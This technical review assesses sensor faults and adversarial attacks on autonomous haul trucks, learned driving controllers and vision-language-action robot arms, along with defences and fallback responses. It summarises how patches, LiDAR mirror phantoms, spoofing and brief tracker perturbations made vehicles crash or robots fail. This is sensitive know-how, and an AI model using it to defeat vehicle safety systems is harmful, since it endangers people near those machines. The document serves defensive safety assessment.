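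The experiment also compared lasting and intermittent errors. In the intermittent runs, a random draw in every control cycle, about every 14.5 ms, determined whether the software injected the error. In the "permanent" runs, a single draw at the start determined whether the error was present for the whole run or not at all. The probabilities were the same in both groups, so on average an error was present about 18% of the time in each. Even so, the odds of a collision were 3.86 times the baseline in the permanent group and 2.34 times in the intermittent group.

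The 3.86 figure understates the danger of a lasting error, because most runs in that group contained no error. If the error-free runs had collisions at the baseline rate, about one in five of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 to 7.0 m on average. Some difference between the two sets of runs other than the injected errors probably contributed, because the distance fell by as much at an error probability of 1%, where 99% of the permanent runs had no injected error. The collision results look more reliable, since the odds of a collision at 1% and 5% did not differ significantly from the baseline.

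The effect of an error depended heavily on the traffic. Turning the sensor's view 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but turning it to the left had no significant effect. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle reduced collisions. Delaying the data by 0.29 s made no significant difference, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds of a collision. All the runs used one crossing and a simple controller, so a mine would have to repeat the test with its own intersections, speeds and priority rules.

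### Faults in fused sensors

Sensor fusion can also remove an error before it reaches the tracker. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this with Baidu's Apollo, which combines cameras and LiDAR. They simulated 16 types of camera fault and eight types of LiDAR fault, each in 100 traffic scenarios. They ran every scenario with and without the fault and counted only violations that the fault caused.

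| Fault | Average number of violations in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| LiDAR tilted | 95 |
| LiDAR shifted | 91 |
| Rain, snow or dirt on the LiDAR | 86 |
| LiDAR beams lost through ageing | 61 |
| Broken camera lens | 34 |
| Snow on the camera lens | 23 |
| Dust on the camera lens | 2 |
| Camera tilted or shifted | less than 1 |

Fusion compensated for many camera faults but few LiDAR faults. Apollo takes its distances mainly from the LiDAR, and a tilted LiDAR shifts the measured position of every object in every sweep. The false positions are consistent with one another, so they give a tracker no basis for rejecting them. The same fault is a concern for haul trucks, which often rely on LiDAR and work on rough roads that can knock a sensor out of alignment.

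The numbers are not crash probabilities, because Tian and colleagues used a search program to find harmful fault settings. Random settings caused fewer violations. The violations also included blocking traffic, speeding, running a red light and failing to arrive, so a truck that stops safely because its LiDAR is faulty could count as a failure.

Strong light had a greater effect when it dazzled both the camera and the LiDAR, which is a common-cause failure. Fusion could not recover the missing data because both sensors had lost the same part of the scene.

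Tian and colleagues also tried to reproduce some of the simulated violations with a real driverless car, using cardboard boxes in place of people and vehicles. On average, 60 to 62% of these violations occurred again with camera faults, 80 to 82% with LiDAR faults, and 92% with strong light. These figures support the simulation results, but they cover only cases that had already failed in simulation. They also don't show how much radar would help a haul truck with the same LiDAR fault.

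### Do attacks on a detector cause crashes?

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues argued that many published attacks would not affect a complete vehicle. They filmed stop signs with printed attack patterns at distances from 45 to 4 m and measured how often camera-based detectors missed the signs. They then applied those miss rates to a simulated car with tracking, planning and control.

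The best attack had an average success rate of 71% against the detector it targeted. Yet none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), because the tracker always confirmed the sign before the car had to start braking.

The 71% also overstates how well the attack worked. It is an average over nine distance ranges, including five beyond 20 m where the detector did not find even a normal sign. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one.

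Tests on commercial cars also support the objection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to hide signs from four car models, and 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car had no effect. Because such cars store the signs they have detected, an attacker has to hide a sign at every moment when the system could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time. An attacker who wants to create a false sign needs just one success, so even a 10% chance at each moment would produce one 65% of the time.

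However, the first stop-sign attacks failed partly because of their design. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them in the 2023 paper for the distances at which the car had to decide whether to brake, the share of runs with a violation rose from zero to about 70%. Even an existing attack, a patterned T-shirt, put pedestrians at risk. In simulation, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one.

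Weaker brakes also help the attacker. With Apollo's tracker settings, one of the original attacks never made the car run the sign when the car could brake at 6.0 m/s², but succeeded in 20% of runs at 3.4 m/s². From 35 mph, the braking distance is about 20 m at the higher rate and 36 m at the lower. The example haul truck slows at just under 2 m/s² on a dry 10% ramp and would need 63 m from the same speed. It therefore has to recognise an obstacle from farther away, where there is less data and hiding attacks often work better.

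An attacker can also mislead the tracker with a brief attack. In recorded road scenes, Jia and colleagues found that shifting an object's detected position in two or three frames was usually enough to give its track a false speed. The tracker then followed the false path and, for a short time, did not report the real object. Jia and colleagues did not test this on a moving vehicle, but the laser attack by Sato and colleagues made a small driverless vehicle drive into an inflatable car.

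More recent work measures the vehicle's behaviour directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites the 2023 objection as a reason for testing attacks on small robot cars. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that errors measured without feedback do not fully predict safety in closed-loop driving.

The objection is right that an assessor should not accept an average success rate against a detector, high or low, as proof of whether a truck will crash. The assessor also needs to know how long the error lasts without interruption, how long the tracker remembers an object, and how far from the object the truck must begin to brake.

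### A missed obstacle on a ramp

The collision rates for simulated cars do not apply to a haul truck, which has to act much earlier. At 40 km/h, an emergency brake set to trigger at a time to collision of 1.2 s would respond about 13 m from a parked vehicle. With a total delay of 3 s, the example truck needs about 65 m (5.8 s) to stop on a dry 10% ramp and 97 m (8.7 s) on the wet ramp.

Suppose the truck is descending the dry ramp towards a broken-down light vehicle. To stop 5 m short of it, the truck must begin to respond 70 m away. At that point, dust hides the vehicle for one second. In this example, the LiDAR makes ten sweeps a second, and the tracker confirms an object after three detections and drops it after five misses. Wang and colleagues took these two tracker thresholds from open-source road software.

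The tracker drops the vehicle after half a second and confirms it again 1.2 s after it disappeared. If the software cancels the braking command when the track disappears, the truck travels another 13 m before it starts to respond again, and it hits the vehicle at about 20 km/h.

A gap delays the truck's response only if it outlasts the tracker's memory of the vehicle. A gap of 0.4 s would cause no delay, but a gap of 0.6 s would delay the response by 0.8 s, or about 9 m of travel. The error budget multiplies the gap by the truck's speed, so it allows too little for the 0.6 s gap. Even after the one-second gap, the truck would have stopped in time if the tracker's memory had lasted 2 s, or if the software had kept braking until it had evidence that the road was clear.

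The broken-down vehicle is stationary, so the closing speed is the truck's own speed. A moving vehicle would make matters worse, because the tracker would also have to work out that vehicle's speed.

### A phantom obstacle on a wet road

Suppose an empty truck is taking the slippery 61 m curve from the grip example at 40 km/h, which leaves a friction coefficient of only about 0.14 for braking. Spray from a passing vehicle scatters the laser light in three successive sweeps, and the tracker confirms an obstacle that isn't there.

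If the software cancels the braking command when the tracker drops the phantom, the command lasts only about half a second. The main brakes may hardly act in that time, although a retarder could respond sooner. If the emergency stop instead continues until the truck is stationary, braking could require several times the available grip. Continuing to brake would prevent the collision on the ramp, but here it could send the truck out of its lane.

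With locked wheels, the truck would continue almost straight instead of following the curve. It would cross the 2.3 m gap to a passing truck after travelling about 17 m, in less than two seconds. This is a worst case, because the stability controller should try to prevent the wheels from locking.

The second example has more evidence from mines than the first, because trucks at Jimblebar slid after sudden detections. The published records do not show how long those detections lasted. The table separates measurements from reasoning in both examples.

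| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Sensors on a mine truck lose a small obstacle intermittently | Liu and colleagues measured this in an open pit |
| Dust hides a vehicle for a full second | Assumption |
| The tracker confirms after three detections and drops after five misses | Settings from road software, assumed for the truck |
| The software cancels braking when the track disappears | Assumption |
| The brakes take 2.5 s to act | MSHA guideline for large trucks |
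| The truck hits the vehicle at about 20 km/h | Calculation |
| Spray creates a phantom in three successive sweeps | Assumption |
| A sudden detection makes a truck brake and slide | Pascoe and colleagues found this in incident records |
| The truck uses up its clearance after about 17 m | Calculation for locked wheels |

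## Sensor perturbations in learned driving and robot controllers

The example truck hit the broken-down vehicle on the dry ramp partly because its tracker dropped an object after five missed sweeps, a rule that an engineer can find and change. An end-to-end controller may have no such rule. It is a neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking commands, or into a short path for the vehicle to follow. It may still represent obstacles internally, but it does not have to produce a list of objects that other software can check.

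In their 2022 review, Shen, Wang and colleagues wrote that industry mostly used separate stages because they were easier to debug and to combine with fixed safety rules. End-to-end designs were then used only for demonstration. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues report in *Off the Rails* (2026) that this has begun to change on roads, with growing commercial use of planners that generate the vehicle's path with a neural network.

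### Do haul trucks use them?

Hitachi, Komatsu and Caterpillar do not mention an end-to-end controller in their published descriptions of their haul trucks. Suppliers publish little about their software, so a commercial truck could still have one, and an assessor has to ask the supplier. The results below apply only to trucks that have such a controller.

Researchers have built such controllers for mines, but the published tests are in simulation. *FusionPlanner* (2023) presents one for mining trucks and describes systems with separate stages as widespread in industry. *UnsDrive*, which has co-authors at the Chinese company Waytous, leaves tests on physical mining trucks to future work. Its planner reached the destination in 69% of closed-loop runs, compared with 58% for the next best planner. In a test where the plans did not move the truck, only 0.19% led to a collision within three seconds.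 The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a closed-loop run lasts longer and can also fail if the truck leaves the road or runs out of time. Even so, a low collision rate for short plans is poor evidence that a truck will complete its trip.

### How a small change grows

Let f(x) be the controller's command for sensor reading x, and let K be its sensitivity, the largest change in the command per unit of change in the reading. For a perturbation d no larger than e,

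‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ K‖d‖ ≤ Ke

If K is large, even a small e allows a large steering error. Random noise rarely produces an error close to this limit, but an attacker searches for a change that does.

The wrong command then moves the vehicle, which changes the next reading. Let D be the distance between the truck and where it would have been without the perturbation. In a simple model, each control cycle multiplies D by a factor q and adds at most c, which is proportional to Ke:

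next D ≤ qD + c

If the controller steers back towards the lane, q is below 1 and D cannot exceed c/(1 − q). With c = 2 cm and q = 0.95, that limit is 40 cm. With q = 1.05, D can pass the 2.3 m clearance from the lane example after 40 cycles, or four seconds at ten cycles a second. The same learned controller may have q below 1 for small deviations but above 1 two metres from the lane centre, where it had few training examples.

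### An adversary that alters observations

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy. In 2017, Huang and colleagues showed that small changes to the input images could make policies for Atari games fail. Later attacks altered only some of the frames, or steered the policy towards a situation the attacker had chosen.

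Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a formal model. The world is in a true state s, but the adversary shows the controller a false state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. The policy π chooses action a with probability π(a | ŝ). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which depends on the true state. The value of the policy against the strongest adversary is

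V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

R is the immediate reward, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. At every step, the adversary picks the false state that leads to the lowest total reward over current and later steps. For a haul truck, s could be the true position and B(s) the set of false positions that the position filter would accept.

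Under this model, there may be no policy that is best in every state, and predictable behaviour can be a weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a three-state example in which the normally optimal policy gets no reward, because the adversary always shows it a state that calls for a different action than the true state does. A policy that chooses actions at random still gets some reward.

They also proved that the loss of value is at most α times the largest change that a false state can cause in the action probabilities. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward for one step, but the value cannot fall by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1%.

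Their experiments with simulated walking robots compared random and deliberately chosen perturbations under the same size limit. The table gives the average reward.

| Simulated robot | No perturbation | Random | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors reduced the hopper's reward by 8%, while the strongest attack tested reduced it by 77%. The humanoid did slightly better with random errors than without. Testing only with random sensor noise would have missed all three robots' weakness to attacks, and stronger attacks may exist.

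### End-to-end driving

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated 1,130 m city route with dense traffic. The tests altered only the camera images and left the LiDAR data intact. One alteration imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's image stabiliser. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

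| Blurred camera frames | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

A score of 36 corresponds to two collisions with vehicles in just over a kilometre, even though the blur affected fewer than two of the 20 frames in each second and the LiDAR data was intact. Interfuser's additional safety controller probably explains why its score fell less at the lighter settings. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

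The results for weaker disturbances are erratic. Simulated electromagnetic interference of medium strength left Transfuser's score at 100 when it affected every fourth frame, but cut it to 21.6 when it affected only every 11th frame. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important at that moment. The tests used a single route, so individual scores are unreliable, but the collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss. The blur generally did more damage than small, calculated changes to the pixels, even though it was not tailored to either system. Vibration on a haul road can also blur images.

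Bouzidi and colleagues tested four planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the one with the highest score. They calculated changes to the front camera image that altered each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The planners' overall performance scores fell by 40 to 80%, and 26 to 51% of scenes ended in a collision. Choosing between paths makes these planners vulnerable, because if a safe path scores only slightly higher than an unsafe one, a tiny change in the scores can make the planner choose the unsafe path. The vehicle's path can therefore change abruptly even if each score changes smoothly. Two of the planners also scored collision risk and whether a path stayed on the road, but those scores came from the same altered image.

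UnsDrive likewise generates several paths and chooses the one with the highest score. It penalises paths through space that its sensors have not observed, and it identifies that space directly from LiDAR geometry. A camera attack would not alter this step, but it could still affect other parts of the score. No published test shows how much protection this gives.

The attack by Bouzidi and colleagues required full access to the planner and took one to two seconds to compute, which is too slow for live video. The changes were digital, and the tests used a benchmark based on recorded scenes, in which other traffic does not react to the vehicle.

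Ordinary control software can stop a misled network from steering the vehicle. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed patterned patches in a driving simulator and tested three complete driving systems. Two of the systems steered towards the next GPS point if the network's direction differed too much from it. Attacks meant to stop the vehicle often worked across systems, but attacks on steering had to be adapted to get past each system's controls. A haul truck's stored route could provide a similar check on steering, but it would not prevent a false stop, which can make a truck slide on a wet road.

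Patches can also work outside a simulator. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a test on a physical platform with patterns displayed on a phone screen. The average steering angle was 1.4 degrees without an attack, 20.5 degrees to the left with one pattern and 13.1 degrees to the right with another. The patterns controlled the direction of the error, but the angles do not transfer to a truck with different steering and cameras.

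### Robot arms that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. Most of the evidence comes from tabletop robot arms. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested the open-source model OpenVLA on 40 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Without perturbation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of attempts.

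| Largest change per pixel | Failures with random noise | Failures with calculated changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24% | 39% |
| 4/255 | 25% | 91% |
| 8/255 | 24% | 100% |

At 4/255, or 1.6% of the brightness range, random noise made almost no difference, while the calculated changes made nearly every attempt fail. The attacker needed access to the part of the model that processes images and had to recompute the changes for every frame. The attacker also altered the images digitally rather than placing an object in front of the camera.

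Random noise can also cause failures. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports average failure rates of 48% with Gaussian noise and 85% with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. These disturbances did not have the same size limit as those of Zhang, Tao and colleagues, so the results do not conflict. A claim that a controller tolerates noise needs to specify the type and strength of the noise.

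Removing the perturbation may not undo its effect. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm with a digital patch covering 5% of the image. They made the patch with a method from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025). While the patch was present, the arm's success rate on a set of long tasks fell from 91% to 9%. A random patch of the same size reduced it only to 80%.

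Wu and colleagues then removed the patch two seconds after it began to affect the arm's actions, and only 36% of the attempts still succeeded. To test whether the size of the errors explained this, they separately added random errors of equal size to the arm's normal actions. The arm then succeeded in 90% of attempts, and in 87% when the random errors always pointed in the same direction. The attack had evidently moved the arm into positions from which it was unusually hard to finish the task.

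The failed attempts ran out of time rather than causing irreversible damage. A truck may have less chance to recover, because it could leave its lane or hit something first. For a truck with a learned controller, detecting an attack quickly would matter as much as detecting it at all.

Tests with physical objects show smaller but still serious effects. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a sphere with a calculated surface pattern in view of simulated and real robots, and report that it reduced average success by 31 to 40% for two models. An attacker may also need to see only the start of a task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a patch from the first 40 frames of each task. In simulation, 72 to 90% of attempts then failed, depending on the set of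 tasks. These rates include attempts that would have failed without a patch.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the controller to respond correctly to perturbed readings, but a simple version can impair it even when there is no attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that when they perturbed half of the hopper's training steps in a straightforward way, its reward without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. They had better results when they penalised the controller whenever a permitted perturbation changed its action. The hopper's reward was then 3,523 without an attack and 1,403 under the strongest attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) goes further by training the controller and a learned adversary in turn.

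For vision-language-action models, *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) estimates that adversarial training typically restores 10 to 50% of the lost robustness but reduces accuracy on normal images by 5 to 15%. It argues that some trade-off is unavoidable. In one experiment, however, the penalty used by Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised the humanoid's normal reward from 5,271 to 6,624, perhaps because the original controller was far from the best possible one.

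The protection is also incomplete. In Wu and colleagues' long tasks, an adversarially trained model that took control 0.4 s after the attack began to have an effect completed 49% of attempts with the patch still visible. When it took control after two seconds, it completed 22%, compared with 8% for the original model. Without a patch, it completed 90% and the original 93%, but with 30 attempts per test, this difference is too small to show whether the training reduced performance. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that robustness learned on some tasks helped a real robot arm with others, raising its success rate under printed patches from 20% to 46%.

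### Smoothing and certified bounds

Smoothing makes a controller less sensitive by averaging its commands over many copies of the reading, each with different random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation d can change the average command by at most about 0.4 × ‖d‖/σ of the full command range, where ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the reading.

For images, this guarantee can require so much noise that the image becomes unusable. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes each by 4/255 of the brightness range, ‖d‖ is about 6.1. Limiting the steering change to a tenth of its range would then require noise with a standard deviation of 24 times the full brightness range. For a single position value with an error of 0.3 m, a standard deviation of 1.2 m would be enough, although lane keeping would suffer.

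Smoothing also multiplies the computing work by the number of copies. Averaging can create a dangerous command. If half the copies lead the controller to pass a rock on the left and half on the right, the averaged command steers the truck straight at it.

A guarantee can also come from calculating the range of commands that the network could produce for any reading within the permitted perturbation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do this by replacing each non-linear step in the network with simpler upper and lower limits. The calculation takes only a constant factor longer than running the network, but the calculated range can be much wider than the true one. In the game Pong, one of their controllers kept a perfect score under the attacks tried, yet the method could not certify any of its actions. The lack of a guarantee therefore does not prove that a successful attack exists.

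A tight bound would be useful for a haul truck. If it guaranteed a steering-angle error of at most 0.2 degrees, then by the lane formula that error would move the rear axle sideways by at most about 0.3 m over three seconds at 40 km/h. But the guarantee would cover only perturbations within the stated limit, and a mud patch or a printed pattern can change some pixels from black to white, far beyond 4/255. The guarantee also limits only how far the command can move from the one for the undisturbed reading, so it would not help if that command was already wrong.

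## Designing cross-checks and safe responses

Many obstacle detectors let a truck continue as long as they report no obstacle. Roberts, Winstanley and Corke (1999) pointed out in *Issues in Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mining and Construction Vehicles* that a detector also reports no obstacle when it has failed. They concluded that a system that keeps driving because it detects no obstacle can never be fail-safe on its own.

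An alternative to detecting obstacles is to detect drivable ground. The truck may then enter a patch of road only if its sensors have measured the surface there. With either design, the truck drives over bare road and stops for a boulder, but the designs differ when no signal comes back from a patch. An obstacle detector treats the patch as clear, while a ground detector treats it as unknown and stops the truck.

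Roberts and colleagues also note that engineers usually call a system "fail-safe" when it counteracts failures they have anticipated, but a buyer may take the word to mean that the system cannot fail. Looking for ground is fail-safe only in the engineers' sense.

### Drops, dust and false ground

The case for detecting ground rather than obstacles is strongest at a sharp drop, such as the edge of a waste dump. An obstacle detector finds nothing there because nothing sticks up, but a ground detector finds no surface beyond the edge and stops the truck.

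However, the ground far ahead is hard to measure. Suppose a LiDAR sits 5 m above the road and its rows of laser beams are 0.4 degrees apart. At 76 m, the range the example truck needs at 40 km/h on a dry 10% ramp, neighbouring rows hit the road about 8 m apart. The rows are within 1 m of each other only up to about 27 m, a range that limits the truck to about 16 km/h under the error budget. The truck can fill the gaps by combining seven or eight sweeps as it moves, but it then depends on accurate measurements of its own motion.

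A ground detector stops the truck whenever a dust cloud hides the road. Stopping is the correct response, but it could bring back the frequent stops that Caterpillar worked to eliminate. A wet road can have the same effect, because a layer of water absorbs laser energy, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The truck could then stop because the detector misses the ground, even though braking is most dangerous on a wet road.

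The software used by Otsuki and colleagues identifies the ground first and then deletes weak returns only from the remaining points. Ground seen through dust also gives weak returns, so deleting all weak returns first would leave holes in the ground data.

Roberts and colleagues assumed that any sensor failure would produce missing data. But a LiDAR whose output freezes keeps reporting the drivable ground it measured earlier. An attacker who could place false points accurately enough might also imitate a road surface, although published attacks have mostly created or hidden objects. A ground detector may make it easier to notice attacks that hide an object by deleting or scattering LiDAR points, because the road around the object tends to disappear too.

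### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object in 0.01% of cases. If a fraction s of each sensor's misses has a cause that affects both sensors, and p is the miss rate of each, then

both miss = sp + ((1 − s)p)²

With s = 0.1, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, nearly eleven times the figure for independent sensors. Adding a third sensor with the same shared cause would lower it only to 0.10%, while keeping two sensors and halving the shared fraction would lower it to 0.06%.

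Two sensors can share a cause of failure even if neither fails completely. Suppose a truck drives through dust 2% of the time, and each sensor misses 40% of objects in dust and 0.2% elsewhere. Each sensor then misses about 1% of objects on average. In dust, however, both sensors miss the same object 16% of the time (40% of 40%). Overall, they both miss about 0.32% of objects, which is 32 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent.

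The rule for combining the sensors determines how many false stops the truck makes. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of objects and reports a phantom in 1% of clear cases, and that the phantoms are independent.

| The truck stops if | Missed objects, independent | Missed objects, a tenth with a shared cause | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports an object | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.99% |
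| Both of two sensors report it | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three report it | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting looks like the best compromise, but the third sensor has to work on a different principle. If a truck with one LiDAR and one radar gets a second LiDAR, dust can blind both LiDARs, which then outvote the radar. *Future Mining* (2026) reports that dense dust makes ordinary camera images useless, so a camera would not help much either.

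Similar software can also cause different sensors to fail in the same way. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot with several sensors, several algorithms for each sensor and a separate safety controller that compares their outputs. It advises against one LiDAR method for detecting pedestrians because the stereo camera already used a similar algorithm.

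### Self-tests and agreement between sensors

A self-test checks whether a sensor is working before the driving software uses its data. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes an off-road research truck whose software looks for corrupted data and low update rates. It also logs voltage, temperature and link quality so that engineers can trace faults. But recording every data stream overloaded the truck's computers and made sensor drivers fail. Monitoring can therefore cause faults if it competes with the driving software for memory.

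A sensor's self-test may not detect a false signal from outside, because the sensor is working normally. Comparing two sensors of the same type can sometimes reveal the false signal. Zhang and colleagues list comparisons between satellite receivers among the defences against spoofing. For example, if two antennas 5 m apart on a truck report the same position, a single transmitter may be sending both the same false signal.

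Comparing different types of sensor is harder. According to *Seeing is Deceiving*, such checks rely on disagreement being rare and a sign of spoofing. Neither is true on a dusty haul road, where radar may detect a vehicle that LiDAR cannot.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. *Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (2026) reports a detector for false echoes in radio sensing. In simulation, it found 99.09% of spoofed samples, with a false-alarm rate of 0.42%. Half of the 20,000 test samples were spoofed. If only one sample in 10,000 were spoofed, about 98% of the alarms would be false. The truck's response to an alarm therefore also has to be safe when there is no attack.

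A truck that detects an error in its position still needs a trustworthy estimate to steer by while it stops. Monitors that look for abnormal behaviour can raise an alarm but don't supply that estimate, and Nagata and colleagues note that most defences against LiDAR spoofing protect object detection rather than positioning.

### Physical plausibility

A solid object blocks light, so a LiDAR should receive no returns from directly behind it. *Navigating Threats* describes CARLO, a defence that treats a detected object as a phantom if many pulses seem to pass through it.

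Mirrors defeat this check. *MirrorGuard* reports that CARLO and another defence, ADoPT, missed all 191 phantoms in tests on recordings of a real mirror attack. The paper's own filter looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then for objects that seem to lie behind them. Since a mirror is opaque, the LiDAR cannot have measured such an object directly. The phantom should also look dark, because the light loses energy at the mirror on the way out and again on the way back.

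The filter removed 96.31% of the phantoms' returns in nine recordings from a car moving at about 8 km/h, and 98.30% of the returns it removed belonged to phantoms. In tests where an attacker knew the design and made the phantom twice as bright, the filter removed 89.30% of the phantom's returns in the recordings and 81.6% in simulation, and a simulated car still did not stop for the phantom in any of ten drives. A version without the brightness test removed 89.2% of the phantom's returns in the recordings even when the phantom was 100 times as bright.

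These results are good against an attacker with full knowledge, but the filter has limits that matter for a haul truck. It needs to detect the phantom in four sweeps. At 35 km/h, some simulated phantoms appeared in only three, and the filter missed the phantom in one drive in five at each of two mirror angles. When a real pedestrian stood next to the phantom, the filter removed up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's returns. It also held back about 5% of the LiDAR data for checking, and this data reached the driving software 0.73 s after the sweep instead of 0.13 s. A truck at 40 km/h travels 6.7 m in the extra 0.6 s, and the error budget has to include this distance for objects near a suspected mirror. The tests did not cover bad weather or attacks that hide objects.

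Defences against phantoms often do not work for hidden objects because the detector reports nothing for them to examine. One alternative is to search the LiDAR data for the "shadow", or gap, behind a hidden object. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) explains that overlapping shadows make this difficult in crowded scenes.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) reports that such a check raised false alarms in 4,561 of 7,481 road scenes (61%) that contained no attack, mostly because the software mistook naturally sparse areas for shadows. The researchers had to rebuild the method from its published description, so the original may perform better. Still, the result shows that treating every gap in the data as a possible obstacle could cause frequent false alarms.

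The same paper tested whether randomly deleting LiDAR data would disrupt an attack that hides cars. Discarding 10 of the 30 narrow sectors the attack had altered reduced its success rate only from 99% to 59%. Deleting that much data could also make the truck miss real rocks.

### Consistency over time

Attackers often struggle to keep a false object in the right place from one moment to the next. Zhang and colleagues explain that checks over time look for the resulting jumps, gaps and impossible movements. A steady error is harder to find this way. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* notes that a motion-based check may struggle with a stationary object. Such a check could therefore miss a false vehicle that appears to be parked on a haul road.

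Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the response. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) measured this trade-off by changing how long a suspicious reading had to last to trigger an alarm. Shorter periods caused more false alarms, while longer ones delayed detection and lowered the detector's overall score. The false-alarm rate also varied more between training runs on two other datasets, so a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another site. The same trade-off applies to the cumulative test for slow GNSS drift.

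Another method learns how a vehicle normally moves and looks for deviations. Abrar and Hariri tried it on the model car whose depth camera they had blinded with a laser. They report that, at the best threshold, the method missed no attack samples and raised false alarms on 3.98% of normal ones.

Abrar and Hariri's other results are much worse. Across the whole dataset, the same type of model missed about 11% of attack samples and raised false alarms on about 22% of normal ones (recall 0.894, precision 0.801). They do not explain the difference. The threshold test used 3,893 normal samples, but an evenly divided fifth of the data would contain about 9,000, so the 3.98% may come from an unusual subset. They also did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

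### Comparing the map and other trucks

A mine has a map of its roads and many trucks that drive them repeatedly, so it can compare what the trucks detect. *Navigating Threats* describes a defence in which nearby vehicles share LiDAR data and look for discrepancies. Abrar and Hariri object that this works only when the vehicles are within range of each other. On a haul road, another truck may pass the same place within minutes, and the control room can then compare the two trucks' data.

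Agreement between two trucks is weak evidence if they follow the same lane. The mirror image of a parked vehicle stays in one place, so every truck approaching from the same direction may detect the same phantom. A truck coming the other way would view the spot directly and find it empty. Zhang and colleagues add that sharing data depends on good communication and on trusting the other vehicles.

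The software can check LiDAR readings of permanent features against the map. If the map shows an earth bank and the LiDAR finds none, either the sensor is wrong or the bank has moved, and the truck should slow down in both cases. The opposite case, a detected bank that is missing from the map, contributed to the overrides at Jimblebar.

### Choosing a fallback

Engineers of road vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it can no longer drive safely. This usually means slowing down, pulling over or stopping. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this approach assumes less movement means less risk and other traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) likewise warns that stopping alone does not guarantee an acceptable level of risk.

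The 2015 code from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely, whether the machine is operating or shut down, but elsewhere it equates failing safely with shutting down. The wider definition is more useful for haul trucks, because a hard stop can make a truck slide.

The next table shows this for a truck at 40 km/h on the 61 m curve from the grip example. The wet surface has a total friction coefficient of 0.25. The braking distances are for the stated deceleration and exclude the delay before the brakes act.

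| Response | Braking distance | Grip needed, level curve | Grip needed, 10% downhill curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | – | 0.21 | 0.23 |
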